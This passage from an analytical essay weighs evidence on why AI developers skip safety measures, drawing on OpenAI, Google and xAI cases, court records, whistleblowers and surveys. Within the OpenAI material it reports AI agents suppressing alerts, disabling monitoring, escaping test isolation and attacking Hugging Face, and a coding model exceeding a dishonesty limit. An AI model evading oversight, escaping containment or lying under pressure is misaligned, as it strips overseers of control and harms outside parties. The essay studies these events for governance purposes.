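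OpenAI reported the ambiguity in the same document that announced the model. The timing is weaker evidence of its motives than how it resolved the ambiguity, because this was the first model to trigger the clause, and a careful company would also have read the clause closely at that point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two uncertain abilities, which the company treated in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked this ability, based on substitutes such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

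An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgment, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks autonomously. The system card also casts some doubt on OpenAI's assumption. It reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model, saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis.

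OpenAI could immediately act on only the first of the two decisions. It already had safeguards against misuse by customers, and it switched them on. For misalignment, it had spent five months monitoring the models its own staff used, but this system reviewed the models' actions only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm the way an adequate safeguard would.

Incapacity is part of the explanation, because OpenAI had no adequate system in February 2026. But the requirement concerns large-scale internal use, and OpenAI could have met it by letting only a few employees use the model until the safeguards were ready. Rivalry would explain why it didn't, and so would reluctance to slow its own work. Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, which fits both explanations equally well, since restricting the model would have slowed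 OpenAI's engineers whatever its competitors did. OpenAI also said that its monitoring suggested a low tendency to misalignment. A company that believes this will see little benefit in the safeguards and accept little delay to put them in place.

Later events make incapacity less convincing as the whole explanation. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest cyber threshold, OpenAI announced more monitoring of its models' reasoning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI could expand its monitoring within weeks of a crisis, it could probably have done so by February, and the overhead is a plausible reason why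 it didn't.

Still, monitoring of this kind remained hard to get right. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Incapacity explains why OpenAI needed to restrict the model. Cost or rivalry probably kept it from doing so, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

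### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

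The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run more safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model all along.

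That inference is plausible but not certain, because a model can also score higher if it has more time to reason. The promise doesn't depend on that inference, since a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance whichever model produced it, though ARC-AGI-2 measures reasoning and not dangerous abilities as such.

Google's first reply implies that it saw no need for new tests, while its second implies that it had run some but hadn't published them. In the clause that Gallagher quotes, Google promises evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them, so it may have kept its word.

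If Google did run the tests, doubt about them and inability are both unlikely explanations, and the case looks more like a seven-day delay than a refusal. Google may have waited because publishing the results on 12 February might have revealed an unannounced model to competitors. It is equally possible that Google prepares its safety documents for the launch of a main model, and that nobody had decided what to do when a special mode came out first. The change between the two replies fits this second explanation a little better, since a spokesperson who knew of the additional tests would probably have mentioned them at once. The release schedule for the model card, with the dates when it was drafted and changed, would help show which explanation is right.

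### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's case is the clearest of the three, because the company's promise contained a number. The December 2025 version of its framework, which Zhu quotes, made it a condition of deployment to keep "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie when it is under pressure to do so. Gallagher dates the limit to the version of August 2025, which appeared six months after a deadline that xAI had accepted at the Seoul summit.

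About a week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that exceeded it with a score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on a computer than when it only talks.

xAI's stated reason amounts to doubt about the benchmark, since it implies that the benchmark measures nothing important about a coding model. That may be true, but the passage Zhu quotes makes no exception for coding models, and xAI must have known in August that it was about to release one. If xAI had thought the test irrelevant to such models, it could have written an exception a week earlier. Organisational failure explains the missing exception better, if the people who wrote the framework weren't talking to those who prepared the release.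 Cost and rivalry are also possible reasons, because retraining the model would have delayed a launch in a crowded market.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but places it just below the limit, so it must be the rate of dishonesty.) This counts against the idea that xAI was unable to get any model under 50%, though a general model may be easier to train for honesty than a coding model. A score one point below the limit is also what one would expect if xAI had kept training until the model passed. If so, the limit did affect what the company did, at least for the models it thought the limit covered. A company that ignored the limit could have arrived at 49% by chance, and one score can't rule that out.

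In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general standard. It now judges whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Zhu found no published account of the revision. The earlier text had said that xAI planned to add more thresholds based on other benchmarks. If xAI had objected only that MASK suits some models badly, it could have switched to a better benchmark, so the change makes doubts about MASK a less likely explanation. The change doesn't show whether cost, rivalry or poor coordination was behind the release of Grok Code Fast 1. Internal messages from that August week might, especially if they show whether anybody at xAI ran MASK on the model before the company published its limit.

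## Leaks, court records and whistleblowers

Messages that managers wrote to each other while deciding whether to use a safety measure could show reasons that press statements and public conduct leave unclear. Outsiders see such messages only when a leaker, litigant or investigator makes them public, usually for a purpose. Anyone interpreting this evidence should therefore ask how easily its author could have shaped it after the decision, and whether it would have become public if the developer had left the measure unused for a different reason.

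### Ranking inside evidence

Documents written at the time of the decision are the best evidence of this kind, because the people who wrote them didn't yet know how things would turn out. An engineer who writes that a test "will delay us by two weeks" is probably not preparing a defence for a trial three years later. But managers who expect lawsuits learn to discuss awkward matters by phone and put only the presentable reasons in writing.

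Witnesses who testify under oath know how events turned out and which side their answers will help, but they also face cross-examination and the risk of a perjury charge. The oath adds more credibility to testimony about events than to testimony about motives, because a prosecutor has to prove that the witness knowingly said something false. A prosecutor could do this for "I sent the model to the board", which emails can contradict, but it would be nearly impossible for "I thought the test was unreliable".

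People who speak under their own names, but not under oath, risk their reputations and sometimes their careers. Anonymous sources risk less, and readers can't tell whether they witnessed the decision or are all repeating one colleague's story. Fortune relied on unnamed sources for its report that OpenAI refused chips to the superalignment team. Leike's public complaint about a shortage of computing power supports that report, but the support is weaker if he or his close colleagues were among the unnamed sources.

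| Kind of evidence | What discourages invention | Why it might surface under one cause and not another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents from the time | The author didn't know the outcome | Somebody picked out the embarrassing ones |
| Sworn testimony | Perjury law and cross-examination | A party to a lawsuit needed it |
| Named accounts | The speaker's reputation | The speaker was alarmed or angry enough to talk |
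| Anonymous accounts | The reporter's checks | The source wanted a result and risked little |

The order isn't strict, since an anonymous source who gives a date and a figure that others can check may deserve more belief than a sworn opinion about somebody's character. Genuine leaked documents, such as those about a ChatGPT text watermark that The Wall Street Journal described in 2024, can also mislead, because somebody selects what the public sees.

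A calculation with invented numbers shows how much selection matters. Suppose managers exchange 40 messages about a monitor that they end up not using. If the reason is that they doubt it works, each message still has a 10% chance of mentioning its cost, because people in companies talk about money. If the reason is cost, each message has a 50% chance. A message drawn at random is then five times as likely to mention cost if cost is the reason, so an observer who started with even odds and drew such a message should move to 83% for cost.

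Now suppose that an opponent in a lawsuit reads all 40 messages and publishes one that mentions cost. If doubt is the cause, and the messages are independent of each other, the chance that the file contains at least one is:

1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 0.985

If cost is the cause, the chance that an opponent who searches the whole file will find a remark about cost is practically 1. The likelihood ratio is about 1.015, so the message is almost worthless as evidence, even though it is genuine and has the same content as the one drawn at random. Finding no such remark would be much more informative, because it would nearly rule out cost.

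Very large releases reduce this problem, because other people can search the same files for what the first reader left out. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American tobacco companies to open their archives, and the University of California, San Francisco, now keeps more than 14 million of the documents online. These show that the companies knew smoking caused cancer and nicotine was addictive while publicly disputing both. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that Exxon's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and found that 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. Ignorance therefore can't explain why the company stressed uncertainty in public. But executives who accepted the forecasts could still have stressed it to protect profits, to avoid acting before their competitors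 did, or because they opposed regulation on principle. The tobacco files give better evidence of motive, since a 1969 memo at Brown & Williamson calls doubt "our product". But the memo only reveals the aim of a publicity strategy, not why a particular company shelved a safer cigarette.

### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

AI developers have not had to disclose their internal files on that scale. The closest equivalent is probably the record of *Musk v. Altman*, which a jury heard in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's charitable mission. DW reports that he wanted about $150 billion paid to an OpenAI nonprofit and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. Evidence about safety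 came up because his lawyers wanted to show that the company had abandoned its mission and that Altman was untrustworthy.

The most specific evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) describes her video deposition, which the jury saw on 6 May. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviews models before release. A lawyer asked whether she understood this to be true, and she said no. According to AI Directory, she had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and his account didn't match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the board anyway.

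Press accounts had already told much of this story. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that the New Yorker had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. The trial added sworn testimony about an event that others could contradict. Kwon knows what he told Altman, and the board's records should show whether it reviewed the model. Murati isn't a neutral witness, though. She runs another AI company, and *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she also accused Altman of undermining her and setting executives against one another.

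If Murati's account is right, Altman gave a false reason for skipping a review. He may not have known it was false, because he may have misunderstood Kwon. His motive is also unknown. He may have wanted to save time or launch before a competitor, or he may have doubted that the review was useful for an update of GPT-4. Murati sent the model to the board, so this isn't a case of non-adoption, but the review depended, at least that once, on her decision to check what she had heard.

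The story also reached the jury because it was about honesty. If Altman had told Murati openly that the review would take too long, and she had agreed, OpenAI would have skipped a safety measure, but Musk's lawyers would have had less use for the story. A trial about trustworthiness is likely to reveal safety decisions that involved deception and leave out those made openly for bad reasons.

Musk's side also made a stronger claim, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, included this among several facts he expected to prove when he questioned David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. If the New Yorker identified the model correctly, the claim contradicts Murati's testimony, which was shown one day earlier. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out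 to be safe. He was responding to a hypothetical, so his answer is not evidence that Altman skipped the review.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the company was focused on research and often talked about safety when she joined, but gradually became more focused on products. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her main example, which was that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's deployment safety board had evaluated it. Campbell didn't think this model posed a great risk, but she worried about the precedent because the company would need good habits once its models became more powerful.

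Evidence from outside the trial supports the story about India. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, had described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied having used the model there, then looked into it and confirmed that it had. That admission is quite credible because it contradicts the company's earlier denial. It is less clear why the test wasn't reviewed. Microsoft ran the test, so perhaps nobody had made its Bing team responsible for getting the board's approval. The team may also have known about the board and not wanted to wait.

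Campbell's broader testimony is consistent with cost being the reason, because a company that sells products loses more when a launch is late. But she described a change in atmosphere over several years, and did not link it to any particular decision about a safety measure. The Mendocino Voice also reports that she heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the superalignment team, which it had already dissolved in May. Either she or the reporter conflated two events. The error barely weakens her argument, but it shows why a dated document is better evidence than a memory.

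Two accounts of her cross-examination emphasise different answers. In one, she conceded that OpenAI probably needed a lot of funding to build artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities in every area). In the other, she said that the computing power needed for commercial products was not necessarily needed for the mission. The answers are compatible but help opposite sides, so the transcript is worth checking before relying on either.

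Natasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, testified that the board had "real doubts" about what he told it. Helen Toner, another former member, had said much the same in public two years earlier, though not under oath. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation, and that all four directors who fired him had concluded they couldn't believe him. Toner was herself involved in the dispute, and said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

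During Altman's cross-examination, Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, according to DW. Seven accounts are stronger evidence than one, but they aren't independent, because the officials worked together and discussed him with each other. Their testimony mainly makes Altman's own explanations less reliable as evidence. If he often gives convenient reasons, his giving one is weak evidence that it is true, but an investigator would still need other evidence to learn what the actual reason was.

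Altman replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he argued only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that is both safe and powerful. On this view, selling products pays for safety and doesn't compete with it. The argument may be right about the company as a whole, but it can't explain an attempt to skip one review, because the review would have cost little money. OpenAI's lawyers also told the court that the company had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, as PBS reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, they called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's company xAI.

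The verdict was based on the time limit for suing, which Musk had missed. The court didn't decide whether Altman had misled Murati or whether OpenAI had put products before safety, so the verdict neither clears OpenAI on these points nor shows that the court accepted the testimony.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

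California's complaint alleges all its facts "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their client didn't witness but has grounds to think true. In a separate suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of the company's public statements and uses the phrase for everything else. California uses it even for what OpenAI told the state directly, so readers have to check the source of each allegation to judge how strong it is.

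| Allegation | Apparent basis | Causes it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI's own admission to the state | Any |
| It left out or removed safeguards while training and testing models | The state's account of OpenAI's practice | Cost, or doubt that the safeguards belong in a test |
| It "ignored or missed" signs that agents had got out | Events in the weeks before the break-in | Cost if staff ignored them, organisational failure if they missed them |
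| It lacked the monitoring that its own framework calls for | A comparison of the framework with the events | Incapacity, cost or organisational failure |
| Its culture put growth before safety | An inference from the rest | Cost |

The admission about lost control is the strongest evidence, because a company under investigation has no reason to exaggerate such a number, but it shows how often things went wrong, not why. The removal of safeguards may be justified, because testers who want to know the most a model can do have a reason to switch off the training or filters that make it refuse. They then need better barriers around the test, so the important question is why OpenAI relied on barriers that failed.

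The words "ignored or missed" don't establish whether the cause was cost or organisational failure. The state can argue that OpenAI was careless without determining the cause, but a regulator that wants to prevent the next incident needs to know which it was.

The timing gives some support to the claim about growth. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August that experimental models had got around the controls meant to isolate them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two days later the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, but the pause ended on 1 October, according to the complaint described in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing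 and attacked websites* (2026). A company that cared only about growth would probably not have paused at all, though one that cared a great deal about safety might have paused sooner, unless it thought the danger lay in testing rather than training.

The complaint's main weakness is the lack of internal documents. The state served its subpoena on 30 September, as part of the inquiry described in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued less than seven weeks later. By its own account, it had received only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that OpenAI had sent to outsiders. Such messages seldom contain a company's internal reasons. The claim about culture is therefore mostly an inference from OpenAI's conduct and has the same problems as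 all such inferences.

The state says OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. He said it had published technical and independent reports since the break-in, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions or goals. OpenAI's refusal to hand over more is only slight evidence of what the documents contain, since companies with harmless files also resist broad demands to protect trade secrets or avoid setting a precedent.

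Pusateri's wider defence was that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. In early November, OpenAI published a report finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state cites the report as a sign of danger, but it also supports the company's suggestion that nobody yet knows how to supervise such models well. Even if that is true, OpenAI could have run fewer or smaller tests until it knew how, so inability is at best part of the explanation.

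The case may end without establishing OpenAI's motive, just as Musk's did. California wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither claim seems to require proof of why OpenAI acted as it did. For an investigator, the documents that OpenAI has to disclose during the case could be more useful than the outcome, particularly messages from the days when staff decided to let the tests continue.

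### What a costly departure proves

Employees sometimes give up money to be free to speak. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about $2 million. Staff who signed had to keep the agreement secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had agreed not to voice them.

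Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the practice in May 2024. OpenAI answered that it had never taken back anyone's vested (already earned) shares, and it later released former employees from the agreements. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company papers from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. The papers are better evidence than his later statement, but his signature doesn't prove that he read every clause.

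Kokotajlo's refusal qualifies as a costly signal. A person who only held a grudge, or wanted a better job, could have signed and kept the money. He might have hoped for fame or influence, but he couldn't count on either being worth $2 million to him when he refused. He therefore very likely meant it when he said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

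A whistleblower can be sincere without knowing which reason decided the matter. Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance and didn't run the company's launches. He could report what he saw, repeat what colleagues told him and draw conclusions about the leaders' motives. His willingness to give up $2 million suggests he was honest in all three, but it doesn't show that his conclusions were correct, because someone could sincerely give up that much over a misunderstanding. An ordinary witness who attended the meeting may know more about the decision than someone who made a large sacrifice but heard about it afterwards.

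In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. This is a claim about cost, but they did not tie it to any particular safety measure. The letter is more useful for explaining why evidence is missing. Confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing their concerns, and ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over such risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels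 fail.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026 provides clearer information about motives. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said OpenAI staff hadn't deeply taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

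Coxon's description of OpenAI suggests that its staff put too little value on reducing the risk. His description of Anthropic suggests rivalry, and possibly a concern for safety as well. If Anthropic's staff think the world is safer when they are ahead, they have a reason to reject a safety measure that would slow them down, even if they care only about safety. This motive is hard to tell from ambition by conduct alone, because both lead a company to hurry.

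Two people still at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, agreed that staff really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there working on model oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

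Their support is stronger evidence than a second resignation would be, because they had to face their managers the next day. However, they risked less than it appears, because Anthropic has always presented itself as the company that worries about catastrophe. Marks also names cost and rivalry together, without saying which would be enough alone. All three men were explaining why companies build advanced AI, and their reasons may not explain why a developer that is racing leaves out a particular monitor. Its engineers might think the monitor is useless.

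### Who never speaks

Employees who resign in protest are a skewed sample. They are the ones who care most about safety, have lost hope of changing the company from inside, and can afford to leave. Colleagues who thought the company had good reasons for leaving out a test usually stay, and have little reason to describe a decision they found unremarkable. Taken together, accounts by people who left will therefore overrepresent cost and rivalry as reasons for not using safety measures, and underrepresent doubts about the measures, even if every account is accurate.

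Other people stay quiet for financial and legal reasons. Six of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. California's SB 53 has since given some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people in the company. It doesn't cover posts on social media, and it may not cover researchers who train models, as Coxon did. Much of what the law encourages people to report will therefore go to officials before the public.

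Litigants choose evidence that suits their case, and sometimes arrange it to look stronger. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), in a suit over harm to a user's mental health, quotes a warning from OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It then says that OpenAI did not follow through on Altman's assurances, and that Altman, facing competition, "instead" overruled his safety team, squeezed months of testing into a week and rushed GPT-4o to market. But Leike posted that warning on 17 May 2024, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The warning may well describe the conditions in which the company prepared the launch, but it came too late for Altman to have ignored it by launching.

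Both sides in *Musk v. Altman* had an interest in arguing about character. Musk testified that people building advanced AI should not have to produce financial returns. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt didn't dispute the dangers of AI but argued that Musk cared at least as much about profit. Neither side would have gained much by showing that a safety measure went unused because nobody had put it on a checklist, so evidence of such organisational failures is probably more common in the companies' files than in the courtroom arguments.

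Some firms hardly leak. Most of the evidence here concerns OpenAI, which has had a public board fight, a lawsuit from a wealthy founder and a large staff recruited partly with talk of safety. Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely escaped such resignations before Coxon's. Anthropic may treat safety better, or its staff may trust its leaders more than they should. A developer that employs almost nobody to work on safety has few people who would notice a missing measure, and fewer who would resign over it.

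The absence of leaks from a firm is weak evidence of good conduct. Suppose a careless developer has a 20% chance of a serious leak in any year and a careful one has a 5% chance. An observer who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careless or careful should lower the probability of carelessness from 50% to 46% after a year without a leak. If strict confidentiality agreements and a tiny safety team cut the chances of a leak to 4% and 1%, a year without one lowers that probability only to 49%.

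A longer period without leaks is stronger evidence, but mainly at companies where people are free to talk. Five years without a leak would lower the probability to about 30% at the first developer and 46% at the second, if the chance of a leak each year is independent of the other years. An investigator who compares OpenAI with a more secretive competitor by counting scandals will tend to blame OpenAI, because its employees are freer to speak.

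## Surveys and open letters from AI company employees

Few people resign in protest or testify in court, and those who do differ from the colleagues who stay. A survey can reach some of those colleagues, including the ones who found a decision reasonable. It can also help establish whether the people who know a safety measure best think it works, a question that leaks seldom settle. If a developer's own engineers consider a monitor useless, doubt that it works is a likely reason for leaving it off. If nearly all of them recommend the monitor and it stays off, the reason is probably something else, although the executives who decide may not share their engineers' confidence.

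### Agreement without adoption

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey answered by 51 of the 92 specialists invited (55.4%). Twenty-five of them worked at AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The respondents rated up to 50 statements about what laboratories should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

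On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice. Several practices each had 98% agreement, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models. Laboratory staff agreed more strongly than other respondents, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia.

Respondents also supported a chief risk officer, a board committee on risk and an internal audit team, with average ratings of 1.3 to 1.4. As far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public information, no laboratory had any of these. Many large companies in other industries have all three, so inability is an unlikely explanation, and the staff who answered evidently didn't think them useless. Rivalry isn't a very plausible explanation either, since one more executive hardly slows a company down unless that executive can stop a launch.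 The remaining explanations are cost, organisational failure and delay, as the laboratories were growing quickly and may not have got round to it.

Rewards for outsiders who report flaws are a similar case. They got an average rating of 1.5 in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, but half of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored had published no such scheme. The comparison is loose, because those companies include Apple and Palantir, which aren't the kind of laboratory that Schuett and colleagues meant.

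The 98% agreement is weaker evidence against doubt about the practices than it looks. The statements were abstract, which Schuett and colleagues think raised agreement, and they left out what a laboratory would have to give up to follow them. Somebody can agree that laboratories should commission audits and still reject a particular audit. The statements were also about laboratories in general, so a person who wanted their own laboratory to adopt a practice only if every other laboratory did would have agreed too. Nobody asked the respondents for their reasons.

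Schuett and colleagues also picked people with a record in safety and governance, who may think differently from those who run product launches. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the field may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not bother to read about it. Either way, a company's safety staff can nearly all support a safety measure while its product managers see little point in it.

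Support was weaker for two practices that later caused disputes. Treating internal use of a model like a public release had an average rating of only 1.0, and critics later accused OpenAI of neglecting safeguards for internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. Treating updates like new models averaged 1.1, with 13.7% against, and Google's update of Deep Think raised the question of whether to do so in 2026. It is therefore harder to rule out doubts about the need for these two practices than doubts about the need for, say, outside audits.

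Laboratory staff were also less supportive than other respondents of some measures that would have slowed their employers or opened them to outside scrutiny. They rated pausing development when tests reveal dangerous capabilities at 1.4 on average, compared with 1.9 among the others. They rated notifying a government before releasing a powerful model at 0.5, compared with 1.5 in academia and 1.0 in civil society. With so few respondents, none of these differences is statistically significant.

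### When most people don't answer

Private interviews can reach people who would never sign an open letter. In March 2024, Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes some of their comments. One person attributed their laboratory's "lax approach to safety" to a wish not to slow its work on more powerful systems, which is consistent with either cost or rivalry as the reason. Another thought their laboratory lacked adequate measures to contain a human-level AI, even though it expected to build one soon. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said many of these people believed they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public.

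Neither such remarks nor press reports show how many employees hold a view. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), by the Axios reporter Madison Mills, draws on conversations with more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a prediction rather than an account of a past decision. Others said researchers had found no way to control the most advanced models, which points to incapacity.

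A survey has a count, but its result can still depend heavily on the people who didn't answer. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees. Only 200 of them (20%) answer a survey, and 140 of those (70%) report that schedule pressure overrode a safety concern. If none of the 800 silent employees saw this happen, the true share is 140 in 1,000, or 14%. If all of them did, it is 940 in 1,000, or 94%. With *r* for the share who answer and *p* for the share of those who say yes, the limits are:

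lowest possible share = *r* × *p*

highest possible share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

With a response rate of *r*, the gap between the limits is always 1 − *r*, which is 80 percentage points here. A company with ten times as many employees and the same response rate would have the same gap, so more answers narrow it only if the response rate rises.

An investigator can narrow the range only by making an assumption about the employees who didn't answer, and two opposite assumptions are reasonable. If people with a complaint are more likely to answer, those who didn't are less likely to have seen such pressure, and the true share is between 14% and 70%. If fear keeps the people with the most to report from answering, the true share is between 70% and 94%.

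A higher response rate greatly limits how much the people who didn't answer could change a survey's result. In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) supported outside audits. Even if everyone who didn't answer disagreed, those 50 would still be a majority (54%) of the 92 people invited, though the researchers had chosen that group by hand.

The 140 in the example is also a count of employees rather than events. All 140 may have watched the same launch, so the figure could reflect one bad decision or dozens.

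The wording of a question can distort a survey's results as much as a low response rate can. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet about safety concerns. But the question also covered concerns about capability or accuracy, so the figure would include somebody who said nothing about an exaggerated product demonstration. It also can't be applied to frontier developers unless the agency can show that the respondents work for them. The reasons people gave for keeping quiet are more interesting, with 42% fearing that the industry would blacklist them and 40% fearing that they would lose shares in their company.

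### Questions people are afraid to answer

Those fears can also affect what people tell a researcher. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may hold back because they benefit from a launch or a rising company valuation, because evidence that the company knew of a danger can be used against it in court, or because confidentiality agreements may forbid them to talk. Its recommendations include anonymous surveys. However, anonymity works only if employees believe in it, and in a safety team of six people, a few answers about role and experience can identify somebody.

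Statisticians have methods that protect people even if somebody reads their individual answers. In one version of randomised response, each employee secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they have seen schedule pressure override a safety concern. If it lands heads, they say yes whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, they answer honestly. Half of all employees therefore say yes because of the coin, and the researcher can work out the rest:

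share who say yes = 1/2 + 1/2 × true share

If 60% say yes, the true share is 20%. An employer who sees that a particular person said yes learns little, because the chance that the person really saw such pressure rises only from 20% to 33%. But with 200 answers, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

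In a list experiment, the researcher divides employees into two groups at random. One group gets four harmless statements, such as "I have worked on more than one model", and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other group gets the same four and a fifth about schedule pressure. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of employees have seen the pressure. Nobody reveals which statements apply to them unless all five do, so the researcher should include harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

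List experiments need even more people. If answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, two groups of 100 would give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% would be consistent with anything from about 2% to 58%. Many safety teams are too small for either method, and neither method captures the views of people who never open the survey.

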